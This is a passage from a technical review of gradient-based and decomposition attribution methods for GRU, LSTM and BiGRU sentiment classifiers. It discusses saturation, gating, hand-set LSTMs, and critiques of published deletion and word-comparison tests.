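Decay alone doesn't make gradient times input and integrated gradients disagree. A network that only added up embeddings and kept nine tenths of the total at each step would be linear, so the two methods would agree. Both would correctly give early words small scores, since those words would have little effect. Vanilla gradients would still be wrong, because they would give "the" and "tedious" the same score in the same position and rank a late "the" above an early "fun".

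### When a small score is an error

A network can also store a word by settling into a stable state. One example is a single tanh unit that feeds its state back with a weight of 2, so $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$. Its inputs are one sentiment word with $x_1 = 1$ and then four neutral words with $x_t = 0$. The state goes from 0.76 to 0.91, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.96. With $x_1 = -1$ it would have ended at −0.96, so the first word alone determines the output.

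But the gradient at the first word is only 0.0008, because changing $x_1$ slightly would barely change the final state. The last neutral word has a gradient of 0.084, about a hundred times as large. Gradient times input gives the neutral words zero, but it also gives the first word only 0.0008. Integrated gradients gives the first word the whole 0.96, because it averages the gradients along the path from the baseline, where the unit has not yet settled and the gradient is 16.

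According to Pascanu and colleagues, vanished gradients mean that the network's state is close to an attractor, which it would have reached from any nearby state. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) credits a 1994 paper by Bengio and others with the point that there is a trade-off between storing information robustly against noise and preventing gradients from vanishing. A word that a network has stored very reliably can therefore have almost no gradient.

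Ismail and colleagues tested how far gradients fade in trained LSTMs. They generated sequences of random noise, with 100 steps and 100 numbers per step, then added 1 to the numbers in one block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They scored every number by the absolute value of its derivative, without reducing the scores to one per step, and measured the overlap between these scores and the size of the inputs, where 1 would mean identical maps.

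| Steps holding the signal | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | BiLSTM accuracy | BiLSTM overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 50.7% | 0.000 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 53.2% | 0.000 |
| 70–100 | 100.0% | 0.019 | 100.0% | 0.013 |

The LSTM did little better than guessing when the signal came early. It had not learned to use those steps, so small gradients there were correct. When the signal came in the middle, the LSTM was 98.6% accurate and must have used steps 30 to 70, the only steps that distinguished the classes. The zero overlap in that row is therefore an error of the method. A map with the right pattern but tiny values would also score near zero on this measure, but the example heatmap for this dataset has the wrong pattern too, with importance only in the last few steps.

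We can infer little about the BiGRUs in this report from the BiLSTM results. A classifier that joins the final states of both directions should detect an early signal easily, because the backward layer processes the start of the text last. The BiLSTM performed at chance, so it probably used only the output at the last time step, where the backward layer has processed almost none of the text.

A second experiment by Ismail and colleagues gives better evidence of error in the gradients. They trained an LSTM to tell from brain scans which task a person was doing, using sequences that covered the task and then a rest period. Models trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet when features were ranked by the size of their gradients in the LSTM, more than 70% of the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. They also built a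 modified LSTM that can attend to all earlier inputs at each step, which gives the gradient a short path back to those inputs. Removing the features with the largest gradients in the modified network lowered the original LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the original LSTM evidently relied on features that had small gradients.

In long reviews, though, small gradients can correctly reflect how little the network uses the words. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, trained BiLSTMs on IMDB reviews of more than 100 words. Early in training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state fell to about $10^{-6}$ in the middle of the text, and it recovered only slowly. To test whether the networks neglected the middle, they padded 10,000 training reviews with Wikipedia sentences until two thirds of each text was padding. Accuracy was 85.9% with the review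 at the end of the text, close to the 86.6% without padding, but fell to chance (50.3%) with the review in the middle.

Maini and colleagues also replaced short runs of words with a marker for an unknown word, and the BiLSTM's confidence changed most when the replaced words were near either end of the text. A heatmap that left the middle of a long review pale would have been faithful to these networks. The effect is weaker in short texts. On a ten-class task with texts of under 100 words, moving the real text to the middle of the padding reduced accuracy from 42.4% to 24.2%, still well above chance. In either case, the gradient could not have shown what the network used, so it was necessary to replace words to find out.

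Ismail, Gunady and colleagues later compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and eight other methods on synthetic sequences in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), using models with over 95% accuracy. On LSTMs, masking the highest-scoring inputs reduced accuracy no more clearly than masking at random. Across architectures, however, the methods usually found the right time steps but failed to find the right features within a step. A heatmap over words needs only the time steps, so the results are less damaging for gradients on text than they look.

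### Saturation

A sigmoid or tanh unit passes on almost no gradient when its input is far from zero, whatever made the input that large. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for this effect in an LSTM trained to predict the next word of English text. They took the first ten words of 20 test passages and scaled all ten embeddings together from zero to full size. In all but one passage, the probability of the next word started near zero, fluctuated, and levelled off by the time the embeddings reached full size.

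For the words "the shareholders claimed more", the network gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The scores for that prediction were:

| Score | "the" | "shareholders" | "claimed" | "more" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 | 0.0031 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 | 0.5322 |

Sundararajan and colleagues do not state how they reduced each gradient to one number, but some of the values are negative, which rules out a norm. In another passage, the network had to predict the second mention of the company name "ual". Integrated gradients gave the first mention by far the highest score, while the plain gradient gave higher scores to "after" and "news".

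They prefer integrated gradients here because "than" often follows "more". This argument relies on plausibility, and they did not test it by deleting "more". The flat curves are better evidence because they show that the gradient at the full input misses nearly all of the change in the output, whichever word caused it.

How saturated a GRU or LSTM is depends on the model and the task. In speech recognisers, *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition* (2016) found that most GRU state values clustered at −1 and +1, while most LSTM cell values lay near zero and a few went beyond ±10. A GRU state is a mixture of earlier candidates, so it can be near ±1 only if the tanh units that produced those candidates were saturated. At an LSTM cell value of 10, the output tanh passes about $8 \times 10^{-9}$ of the gradient. Saturation would therefore be common in these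 GRUs, but less severe than in the few LSTM cells with very large values.

Evidence on how often LSTM gates saturate is mixed. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) counts a gate as saturated below 0.1 or above 0.9, and found many forget gates that were often above 0.9, though gates in the first layer were much less saturated. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) found that gate values were spread fairly evenly in an LSTM trained to translate German. None of these networks classified sentiment, so we can't infer from them how saturated the gates in a particular sentiment model will be.

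The softmax saturates too, through the factor $y(1-y)$ in the gradient of a two-class probability. When a method uses a single gradient, this factor doesn't change the ranking of the words. For integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path and gives the most weight to points where $y$ is near 0.5, so explaining the probability instead of the logit can change which word scores highest.

### Multiplication by gates

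Gates multiply, and the methods share out a product differently. The simplest case is

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 x_2 + x_3$$

with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, $x_3 = 0.8$ and a baseline of zero. The output is 1.8. The gradients at the input are $x_2$, $x_1$ and 1, so all three are 1. On the path from the baseline, the gradients at point $\alpha$ are $\alpha$, $\alpha$ and 1, which average to 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

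| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

$x_3$ has the lowest score under gradient times input and the highest under integrated gradients, because gradient times input counts the product twice, once for each factor, while integrated gradients splits it in half. Zeroing either factor lowers the output by 1, while zeroing $x_3$ lowers it by only 0.8, so the double counting is not necessarily a mistake. Gradient times input is better for finding the single word the prediction depends on most, but dividing up the output requires integrated gradients.

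Unlike this example, a real gate passes its input through a sigmoid. Suppose one word controls the gate and another supplies the content, so that $f = \sigma(x_1)\,x_2$ with $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$. The gate is 0.98 open at this input and half open at the baseline, since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$.

| Score | Word that opens the gate | Word that supplies the content | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
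| Gradient times input | 0.07 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.46 |

When a gate is close to 1, gradient times input gives too little credit to the word that opened it. The slope of a sigmoid gate with value $u$ is $u(1-u)$, which is 0.25 for a half-open gate but about 0.01 for one at 0.99. The gradient of the content passes through the open gate, while the gradient of the word that opened it is almost entirely lost. If a network handles words like "not" or "but" by changing gates, gradient times input can therefore understate their effect on the predicted sentiment. Integrated gradients recovers part of the lost credit because its path includes points where the gate still responds to its input.

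### LSTMs with hand-set weights

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights by hand to avoid having to guess whether the network or the method caused a strange heatmap. These LSTMs solve small problems with strings of symbols perfectly, and Hao knows in advance how they do it. In the main problem, the network reads a string of the letters a, b, c and d and decides whether it contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", even if other letters come between the two.

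Hao built two networks for this problem. One uses cell-state entries as counters, four that count the letters and three that count letters that complete one of the pairs. The other simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that is in one of a fixed set of states and moves to a new one with each letter. This network's forget gate stays shut, so the cell state keeps nothing from one step to the next. The network carries its history only in the previous hidden state, which determines which input gates open.

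Hao represents each letter as a one-hot vector, explains the network's logit using a zero baseline, and sums the signed scores over the entries of each letter's vector. In a simpler network that checks whether a string has more a's than b's, this sum is zero for vanilla gradients on every input, because the derivatives for the two letters are equal and opposite. The L2 norm would have given every letter the same positive score, which is correct apart from the sign for b's. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both correctly gave a's positive scores and b's negative ones.

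To test saturation, Hao varied a weight $u$ in the counter-based network and explained its output on "accb". Each counter goes up by $\tanh(u)$, so larger weights saturate the unit. At $u = 8$ the heatmap for gradient times input was blank, because the slope at the input, $8(1-\tanh^2 8)$, is about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and Hao draws anything below $10^{-5}$ as zero. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at $u = 64$.

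The score for "a" faded well before that. In "accb", the "a" matters only because it opens the input gate of the counter for "ab". With Hao's weights, that gate's input is about 4 when $u = 0.7$ and about 14 when $u = 1$, where the sigmoid is practically flat. The "b" supplies the content, and its score lasts longer, as in the small example with one gate.

A separate problem with integrated gradients is that its heatmaps differ across the networks with $u$ at 8, 16 and 64, even though these networks classify every string identically and their counter increments differ by less than 0.001. The networks do respond differently to scaled-down letters, so this doesn't violate implementation invariance. At 3% of full size, a letter raises the counter by 0.24 when $u = 8$ and by 0.96 when $u = 64$. Integrated gradients averages gradients over such inputs, so its scores depend partly on how a network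 responds to letters that never appear in real strings.

Hao also ran a deletion test on 100 random strings that contained at least one of the pairs. It removes the highest-scoring letter, recomputes the scores, and repeats until no pair is left. A good method needs few removals. Unlike deleting words from a review, deleting letters here always leaves a valid input. The average share of the string removed was:

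| Scoring | Counter-based network | Automaton-based network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Vanilla gradient (signed sum) | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counter-based network, partly because of how the methods handle redundant inputs. In "aacb", gradient times input and occlusion assigned zero to both a's, because either one is enough to complete "ab" and removing just one changes nothing. The same could happen with a review that calls a film "awful" twice.

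The result for vanilla gradient doesn't carry over to the L2 norm, which Hao did not test and in which positive and negative components can't cancel. The norm would probably not have helped on the automaton-based network, because with the forget gate shut, gradients from earlier letters have to pass through nearly flat input gates. Both vanilla gradient and gradient times input gave a nonzero score only to the last letter, and integrated gradients gave erratic scores. Occlusion did much better because zeroing a letter resets this automaton to its starting state.

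A fourth network reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. All three gradient methods produced blank heatmaps for it. Hao attributes this to saturation, which can't fully explain the integrated gradients result. The logit for the correct bracket is about 0.76 on the string and 0 at the baseline, so by completeness the exact scores must add up to 0.76. The numerical sum must have missed a very steep rise near the baseline.

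Hao concludes that we should be sceptical of heatmaps, because in practice nobody knows whether a trained network works more like the counters or more like the automaton. Hand-set weights are also more extreme than the evenly spread gates in the translation LSTM. The counter result, where integrated gradients does best, may apply less to GRUs. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020) reports earlier findings that an LSTM can use its memory to count and a GRU can't. A GRU's state always stays between −1 and 1, so it can't hold a running total.

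## What did the direct comparison on GRU, LSTM and BiGRU classifiers find?

Hao's hand-set networks showed how each method can fail, but not which failures matter in a classifier trained on real reviews. Du and colleagues compared all three methods on trained GRU, LSTM and BiGRU sentiment classifiers, using one test of faithfulness and one of plausibility. Gradient times input did better than vanilla gradients and integrated gradients in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was the faithfulness test on the LSTM, where it came last. But both tests favour methods that produce signed scores, and the version of integrated gradients used here probably produced unsigned ones.

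### Six methods on three networks

Du and colleagues trained each architecture twice, once on the two-class version of SST and once on short Yelp reviews. The Yelp data had 80,000 texts for training, 1,999 for development and 5,492 for testing. All the networks started from word2vec embeddings, with random vectors for words missing from word2vec. Training adjusted the embeddings on Yelp but left them fixed on SST. The GRU and LSTM each had a hidden state of 150 numbers, and the BiGRU's had 300, presumably 150 for each direction. Du and colleagues trained each network for 20 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on the development set.

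| Test accuracy | GRU | LSTM | BiGRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.9% | 80.4% | 80.9% |
| Yelp | 90.2% | 92.2% | 93.5% |

All three classifiers reached 100% accuracy on the SST training sentences, so they had overfitted badly. Several of the predictions the paper discusses have confidence above 99%, including one that is wrong.

Du and colleagues used the L2 norm for vanilla gradients and the signed dot product for gradient times input. For integrated gradients, they give neither the reduction nor the number of steps. They also don't say whether they differentiated the logit or the probability. The comparison included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on inputs close to the text, and two versions of their own method.

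Their method, REAT, splits the logit into what each word adds to the hidden state and how much of that the later gates let survive. In a GRU, word $t$ adds $h_t - u_t \odot h_{t-1}$, which is the new state minus the part of the old state that the update gate kept. Each later update gate shrinks this addition, and the output weights turn what is left into a score:

$$S_t = W_c\left[(h_t - u_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} u_k\right]$$

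This takes one forward pass and no gradients. For a BiGRU, REAT does the same in both directions and adds the results. An LSTM's hidden state doesn't follow such a simple rule, so REAT approximates the share kept at each step as $f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$. The simplified version, NaiveREAT, ignores forgetting and uses $W_c(h_t - h_{t-1})$.

REAT's scores add up to the logit, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness. Neighbouring terms in the sum cancel no matter which vector replaces $u_t$, so NaiveREAT's scores add up to the logit too. In the heatmaps of the sentence about the fight scenes, REAT gave "fun" and "tedious" scores of nearly equal size for the undecided GRU, while the scores were mostly positive for the confident LSTM and mostly negative for the BiGRU. Du and colleagues see this match with the predictions as a sign that the explanations are understandable, but scores that must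 add up to the logit would tend to match the prediction anyway.

REAT also leaves out part of a word's effect. If "not" changes how the GRU processes "dislike" one step later, REAT attributes that change to "dislike".

### Deleting one of two clauses

For the faithfulness test, Du and colleagues searched SST for texts that consist of two sentences joined by "but", and found 142. For each method, they added up the word scores in each clause, deleted the clause with the higher total, and recorded how far the probability of the target class fell. They chose whole clauses because deleting a single word can break the grammar and change the prediction even if the word is irrelevant. The average falls were:

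| Method | GRU | LSTM | BiGRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients, as implemented | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| NaiveREAT | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

A higher number is better because it means the method picked clauses the prediction depended on. Among the gradient methods, gradient times input did best on the GRU and the BiGRU, while integrated gradients did best on the LSTM.

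Since these networks are often very confident, the averages mostly reflect the texts where deleting a clause reversed the prediction. If a deletion reduces the gap between the logits from 8 to 3, the probability falls by less than 0.05, even though the deletion removed most of the evidence for the prediction. The GRU's average of 0.301 for gradient times input is what would result if about 43 of the 142 texts flipped from certainty of one class to certainty of the other and the rest did not change.

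Some of the gaps between methods are tiny. Each method chooses between two clauses, so two methods can get different results only on texts where they choose differently. On the GRU, REAT leads gradient times input by 0.010, which adds up to 1.4 over all 142 texts and could come from two of them. On the LSTM, integrated gradients leads gradient times input by 0.054, which requires different choices on at least eight texts.

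The paper gives no standard errors, and its figures appear to come from a single trained network of each kind. As a rough guide, if two methods chose differently on 40 texts and the choice changed the probability by 0.5 each time, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 0.022. A gap of 0.010 would then be noise, and a gap of 0.054 would probably be real for this LSTM, though another LSTM trained from a different random start might reverse it.

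A bigger problem is that Du and colleagues report no results for choosing a clause at random or for always choosing the second one. In English, the clause after "but" often carries the overall opinion, and a GRU or LSTM also reads it last. Always deleting the second clause might therefore score well without using any information about the network. Du and colleagues could have checked this by reporting, for each network, the average fall after deleting the first clause and the average fall after deleting the second. The mean of the two is the expected score of a random choice.

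Without those numbers, we can't tell how much of REAT's success comes from position. REAT multiplies an early word's contribution by more gates than a late word's, so on a GRU or LSTM it tends to give more weight to the second clause. Du and colleagues say REAT beats NaiveREAT because it accounts for forgetting, while NaiveREAT ignores forgetting and can therefore overrate the first clause. They may be right, but a general preference for the second clause could produce the same result.

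Vanilla gradients also often favour late words. In a BiGRU, the backward half favours early words, so the preference for the second clause should largely disappear. Vanilla gradient scores fell from 0.243 on the LSTM to 0.068 on the BiGRU, while gradient times input scores only fell from 0.199 to 0.178. This fits the idea that position had been raising the vanilla gradient scores, although the BiGRU may depend less on either clause.

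Summing unsigned scores also biases the comparison towards the longer clause. "The fight scenes are fun" has five words, and "it grows tedious" has three. If every word had a gradient norm of 0.2, the first clause would score 1.0 and the second 0.6, whichever one the network relied on. Length matters less with signed scores, because those of neutral words can be near zero or cancel out.

A more basic reason the sign matters in this test is that the clauses in these texts often express opposing sentiments. Deleting a clause that counts against the prediction raises the probability, which lowers the method's average, and unsigned scores don't show which clause that is. It is therefore surprising that vanilla gradients, which are unsigned, beat gradient times input on the LSTM. Saturation in the LSTM may have spoiled the scores for gradient times input, or position may have helped vanilla gradients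 enough to make up for the missing sign. The test can't separate these explanations.

Du and colleagues offer a different reason for REAT's overall lead. The gradient methods and LIME score only individual words, and adding up their inaccurate scores makes a clause score even less accurate, whereas REAT scores a phrase directly. For a phrase from word $q$ to word $r$ in a GRU, REAT's formula is

$$S_{q\ldots r} = W_c\left[\Big(h_r - \prod_{j=q}^{r} u_j \odot h_{q-1}\Big) \odot \prod_{k=r+1}^{T} u_k\right]$$

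But this is exactly the sum of REAT's word scores from $q$ to $r$, because the states in between cancel. The same holds for its LSTM and BiGRU formulas. So REAT has no advantage in scoring clauses that it doesn't also have in scoring words. In one of the paper's examples, an LSTM classifies a text as negative because a film "does n't serve up" many laughs. REAT scores "does" as evidence against that prediction but scores the whole phrase as strong evidence for it, because the other three tokens outweigh "does".

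### Comparing a positive word with a negative one

The second test, which Du and colleagues call interpretability, uses texts that contain both a positive and a negative adjective from human-compiled lists. They found 78 such texts in SST and 99 in Yelp. A method passes if it scores the positive word higher than the negative word for the positive class. In "It is ridiculous, of course but it is also refreshing", for example, "refreshing" must score higher than "ridiculous". The table shows the percentage of texts on which each method passed.

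| Method | SST GRU | SST LSTM | SST BiGRU | Yelp GRU | Yelp LSTM | Yelp BiGRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 41.0 | 42.3 | 26.9 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 38.4 |
| Gradient times input | 84.6 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 82.8 | 90.9 |
| Integrated gradients, as implemented | 44.9 | 52.6 | 42.3 | 58.6 | 42.4 | 33.3 |
| REAT | 85.9 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 | 92.9 |
| NaiveREAT | 79.5 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 55.6 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
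| LIME | 73.1 | 80.8 | 73.1 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

Gradient times input beat the other two gradient methods by at least 26 percentage points on every network. The standard error of a percentage is at most 5.7 points with 78 texts and 5.0 with 99, so chance cannot plausibly explain these gaps.

The missing sign is a good explanation, at least for vanilla gradients. A gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to a word, so "ridiculous" can score higher than "refreshing" even if the network correctly treats the first as negative and the second as positive. If neither positive nor negative words tended to have larger gradients, an unsigned method would pass about half the time.

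On the SST BiGRU, vanilla gradients passed the test on only 26.9% of texts, four standard errors below half. The negative word must have had the larger gradient in most of the texts. If the scores were computed from the probability, they would be identical for the negative class, and the same heatmaps would have scored 73.1% on a test that required the negative word to outscore the positive one. So the low percentage doesn't mean that vanilla gradients measured the network's sensitivity incorrectly.

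REAT's lead over gradient times input is much less secure. Converting the percentages back into counts shows that, on SST, REAT passed the test on one more text with the GRU, seven more with the LSTM and two more with the BiGRU. On Yelp, it led by three, one and two texts respectively. Even the lead of seven is less than two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Du and colleagues count REAT as the best method on five of the six networks, but it tied with NaiveREAT on one of these, the Yelp LSTM.

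Even a perfectly faithful method might not reach 100% on the word test. The SST classifiers get almost a fifth of the test sentences wrong, and some of those errors may come from treating a positive word as negative. A faithful method should then score the word as negative and fail the test. This is Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by human labels. The SST LSTM results illustrate how far faithfulness and agreement with human labels can diverge. Of the six methods, integrated gradients as implemented came second on the deletion test but fifth on the word test, while gradient times input came fifth on the deletion test and tied for third on the word test.

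The paper's stronger evidence that REAT can find what a network relies on comes from replacing words. REAT had attributed the LSTM's negative prediction for "talented and terribly charismatic" to "terribly". When Du and colleagues changed "terribly" to "extremely", the prediction switched from 99.97% negative to 81.29% positive, and with "very" it became 99.53% positive. They also changed "extremely" to "terribly" in two positive texts, and the predictions switched from more than 99% positive to 99.00% and 87.70% negative. These replacements test the network directly, so they confirm that it relied on the word. But Du and colleagues selected only a few examples and don't give the gradient methods' scores for them, so gradient times input might have found "terribly" as well.

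They also averaged REAT's scores by part of speech on the SST test set. Superlative adverbs such as "most" had the highest median score in all three networks, while the median for nouns was near zero. This matches how people express opinions, but again it is only evidence that the scores are plausible.

### Which version of integrated gradients?

Du and colleagues say that integrated gradients did not consistently beat vanilla gradients on the word test. However, they probably left out the multiplication by the input and took a norm, in which case they did not test the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed.

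Their description mentions no such multiplication, and the results also suggest it was left out. With a zero baseline, the multiplied version would differ from gradient times input only in where it takes the gradient. Yet integrated gradients passed the word test on fewer than half of the texts for four of the six networks. On the Yelp BiGRU it passed on 33.3%, more than three standard errors below half, while gradient times input passed on 90.9%. Averaging the gradients along the path could make some signs wrong, but it would be strange for it to make so many wrong on all six networks.

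A heatmap in the paper also fits this explanation. A GRU was 99.2% confident that a text about a film "aware of its own grasp of the absurd" was positive. REAT gave "absurd" a negative score. Vanilla gradients and integrated gradients did not, and a score computed as a norm cannot be negative.

Du and colleagues cite a paper by Poerner and colleagues, whose first step is to average the gradients without multiplying by the input. Du and colleagues' description of integrated gradients closely resembles that step. If they followed it and then took the L2 norm, as they did for vanilla gradients, their score would have been unsigned.

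*REAT*, the paper's public repository (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019), lists commands for training the three networks and for running REAT on each, but none for the gradient methods. That the comparison used the unsigned version is therefore still only an inference. A signed version with far too few steps, or with a programming error, could also have produced poor results.

If the inference is right, the comparison did not test the original integrated gradients. Gradient times input beat two unsigned methods on tests that favor signed scores, so we learn little about whether averaging gradients along a path helps on these networks.

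### REAT under another name, and later tests

The ideas behind REAT were not new. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, had scored each word in an LSTM by the change in $\tanh(c_t)$ from one step to the next, as NaiveREAT does with the hidden state. They then used products of forget gates to account for later forgetting. Poerner and colleagues adapted this decomposition to GRUs. They calculate how much of the state after each word survives to the end of the text, and score the word by the increase over the previous step:

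$$S_t = W_c\left[\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} u_k\Big) \odot h_t\right] - W_c\left[\Big(\prod_{k=t}^{T} u_k\Big) \odot h_{t-1}\right]$$

Factoring out the gates that the two terms share gives exactly REAT's formula for a GRU, so an independent test of REAT on a GRU existed before the method was named.

Poerner and colleagues joined ten sentences from different Yelp reviews into one text and checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a review with the class that the network had predicted. On a BiGRU, the decomposition was right 79% of the time, against 69% for random scoring. Gradient times input was right 88% of the time when they explained the logit and 92% when they explained the probability. They advise against the decomposition because it follows only the direct path through the gates, and a word can also affect the output by other routes. They also suggest that it suits GRUs less well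 than LSTMs because GRUs often reorganise their memory abruptly. REAT's narrow lead over gradient times input in the 2019 paper therefore doesn't extend to this test, which used longer texts and single words.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 comparison on the same kinds of classifier with a signed version of integrated gradients and a random choice of clause. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still lists REAT among gradient-based explanations, although REAT uses no gradients.

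The closest later results favour integrated gradients over gradient times input. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) compares the two on GRU and LSTM classifiers with attention, a layer that takes a weighted average of the hidden states at all the words. On its measure, where lower is better, the scores with two kinds of attention were:

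| Classifier | Gradient times input, tanh attention | Integrated gradients, tanh attention | Gradient times input, dot-product attention | Integrated gradients, dot-product attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, GRU | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| SST, LSTM | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| IMDB, GRU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Integrated gradients was ahead in all six comparisons, by a little on SST and by more on the longer IMDB reviews. On GRUs, this reverses the order in the 2019 deletion test. However, attention gives the gradient a short route back to every word, so these results may not apply to classifiers that use only the final state.

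## Which method finds the words whose removal changes the prediction?

In the clause-deletion test of Du and colleagues, each method yielded only one choice per text. Deleting single words allows a finer comparison because each method ranks all the words. In word-deletion tests on sentiment BiLSTMs, gradient times input clearly outperformed vanilla gradients. Integrated gradients outperformed gradient times input overall, but did badly on long reviews when the experimenters removed only a few words. Researchers disagree about whether the prediction for a text with missing words reveals much about the original prediction.

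### Deleting words in both directions

Arras, Montavon and colleagues ran a word-deletion test in 2017 on the BiLSTM that Li and colleagues had trained on the five classes of SST. This network puts 46.3% of the test sentences in the right class, and tells positive from negative correctly 82.9% of the time. Arras, Osman and colleagues used the same network in 2019 to compare more methods. Both groups kept the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and followed the same steps:

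1. Classify every sentence, and separate the correctly classified sentences from the misclassified ones.
2. Score each word for the sentence's true class.
3. In the correctly classified sentences, delete the word with the highest score, then the next highest, and so on. Accuracy starts at 100% and should fall quickly if these words supported the right answer.
4. In the misclassified sentences, delete words from the lowest score upwards. Accuracy starts at 0% and should rise quickly if these words counted against the right answer.
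5. Delete random words for comparison.

In 2017, the researchers deleted up to five words by setting their embeddings to zero. In 2019, they cut up to three words out of the sentence and closed the gaps, and found that zeroing the embeddings gave similar results. Both times, they computed the scores once, on the intact sentence. If two words express the same opinion, deleting one can make the other more important, and scores from the intact sentence don't reflect this. With five classes, a change from "very negative" to "negative" counts as much as a complete reversal.

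### Occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation as yardsticks

Occlusion, which zeroes one word at a time, can measure the fall in either the logit or the probability. It is almost the same procedure as the test, so it should do very well. Arras, Osman and colleagues therefore used the probability version as the top of their scale and random deletion as the bottom:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

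Here $\Delta$ is the average change in accuracy from deleting up to three words. A negative score means the method did worse than random deletion.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and passes it backwards through the network until all of it has reached the words, apart from small losses. Each unit divides what it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

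$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of a unit, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from it to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the weighted sum that unit $j$ receives. In practice, a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. When a gate multiplies a signal, LRP assigns all the relevance to the signal. It passes relevance through a tanh unchanged, whereas backpropagation would multiply the gradient by the tanh's slope. In the toy classifier with "great" and "dull", LRP gives 1.21 and −0.30, the same scores as integrated gradients, with only one forward and one backward pass.

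The results for the BiLSTM were:

| Scoring | Highest-scored words deleted from correctly classified sentences | Lowest-scored words deleted from misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Vanilla gradient (squared L2 norm) | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, logit | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |

Arras, Osman and colleagues report standard deviations under 16 points for the correctly classified sentences and under 5 for the misclassified ones. Gradient times input's lead over vanilla gradients is therefore fairly secure, but LRP and the two versions of occlusion are practically tied on the correctly classified sentences. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with up to five deletions. LRP again beat gradient times input, which again beat vanilla gradients.

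On misclassified sentences, even logit occlusion scored only 50. Arras, Osman and colleagues explain that a class's logit does not reflect the scores of the other classes. Deleting a word can raise the true class's logit but raise a wrong class's logit even more, so the prediction stays wrong. The gradient scores were also computed from the logit, so it is fairer to compare the 31 for gradient times input with 50 than with 100. Gradients of the probability might have done better, but the experiment did not include them.

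LRP's success depends on how it treats gates. Three other rules for dividing a product between gate and signal scored between −3 and 15 in both directions, which is close to random. Apart from the small constant, the successful rule is equivalent to gradient times input with the gates treated as fixed numbers and the slope of each tanh replaced by its average slope between zero and its actual input. Either change could explain the gap between 66 and 97. If the slopes are responsible, integrated gradients should also close part of the gap, because it too averages over the steep part of the tanh.

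Word position may also have affected the results. Arras, Montavon and colleagues found that in sentences of at least 19 words, most of the total score fell in the second half, except when they explained the neutral class. They suggest that reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end. Deleting words from the second half might therefore beat random deletion without using the network to choose the words, but neither group reports that comparison.

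### Why an unsigned score can do worse than random

Suppose the network classifies "The fight scenes are fun but it grows tedious" as positive, but the true class is negative. To correct the prediction, we would want to delete "fun". Gradient times input should give "fun" a negative score for the negative class, so deleting words from the lowest score upwards would remove it early. The gradient norm is likely to be large for "fun", because the output is sensitive to it, so deleting from the lowest norm upwards would remove words like "the" and "are" and leave "fun" in place. Deleting three of the nine words at random would remove "fun" one time in three.

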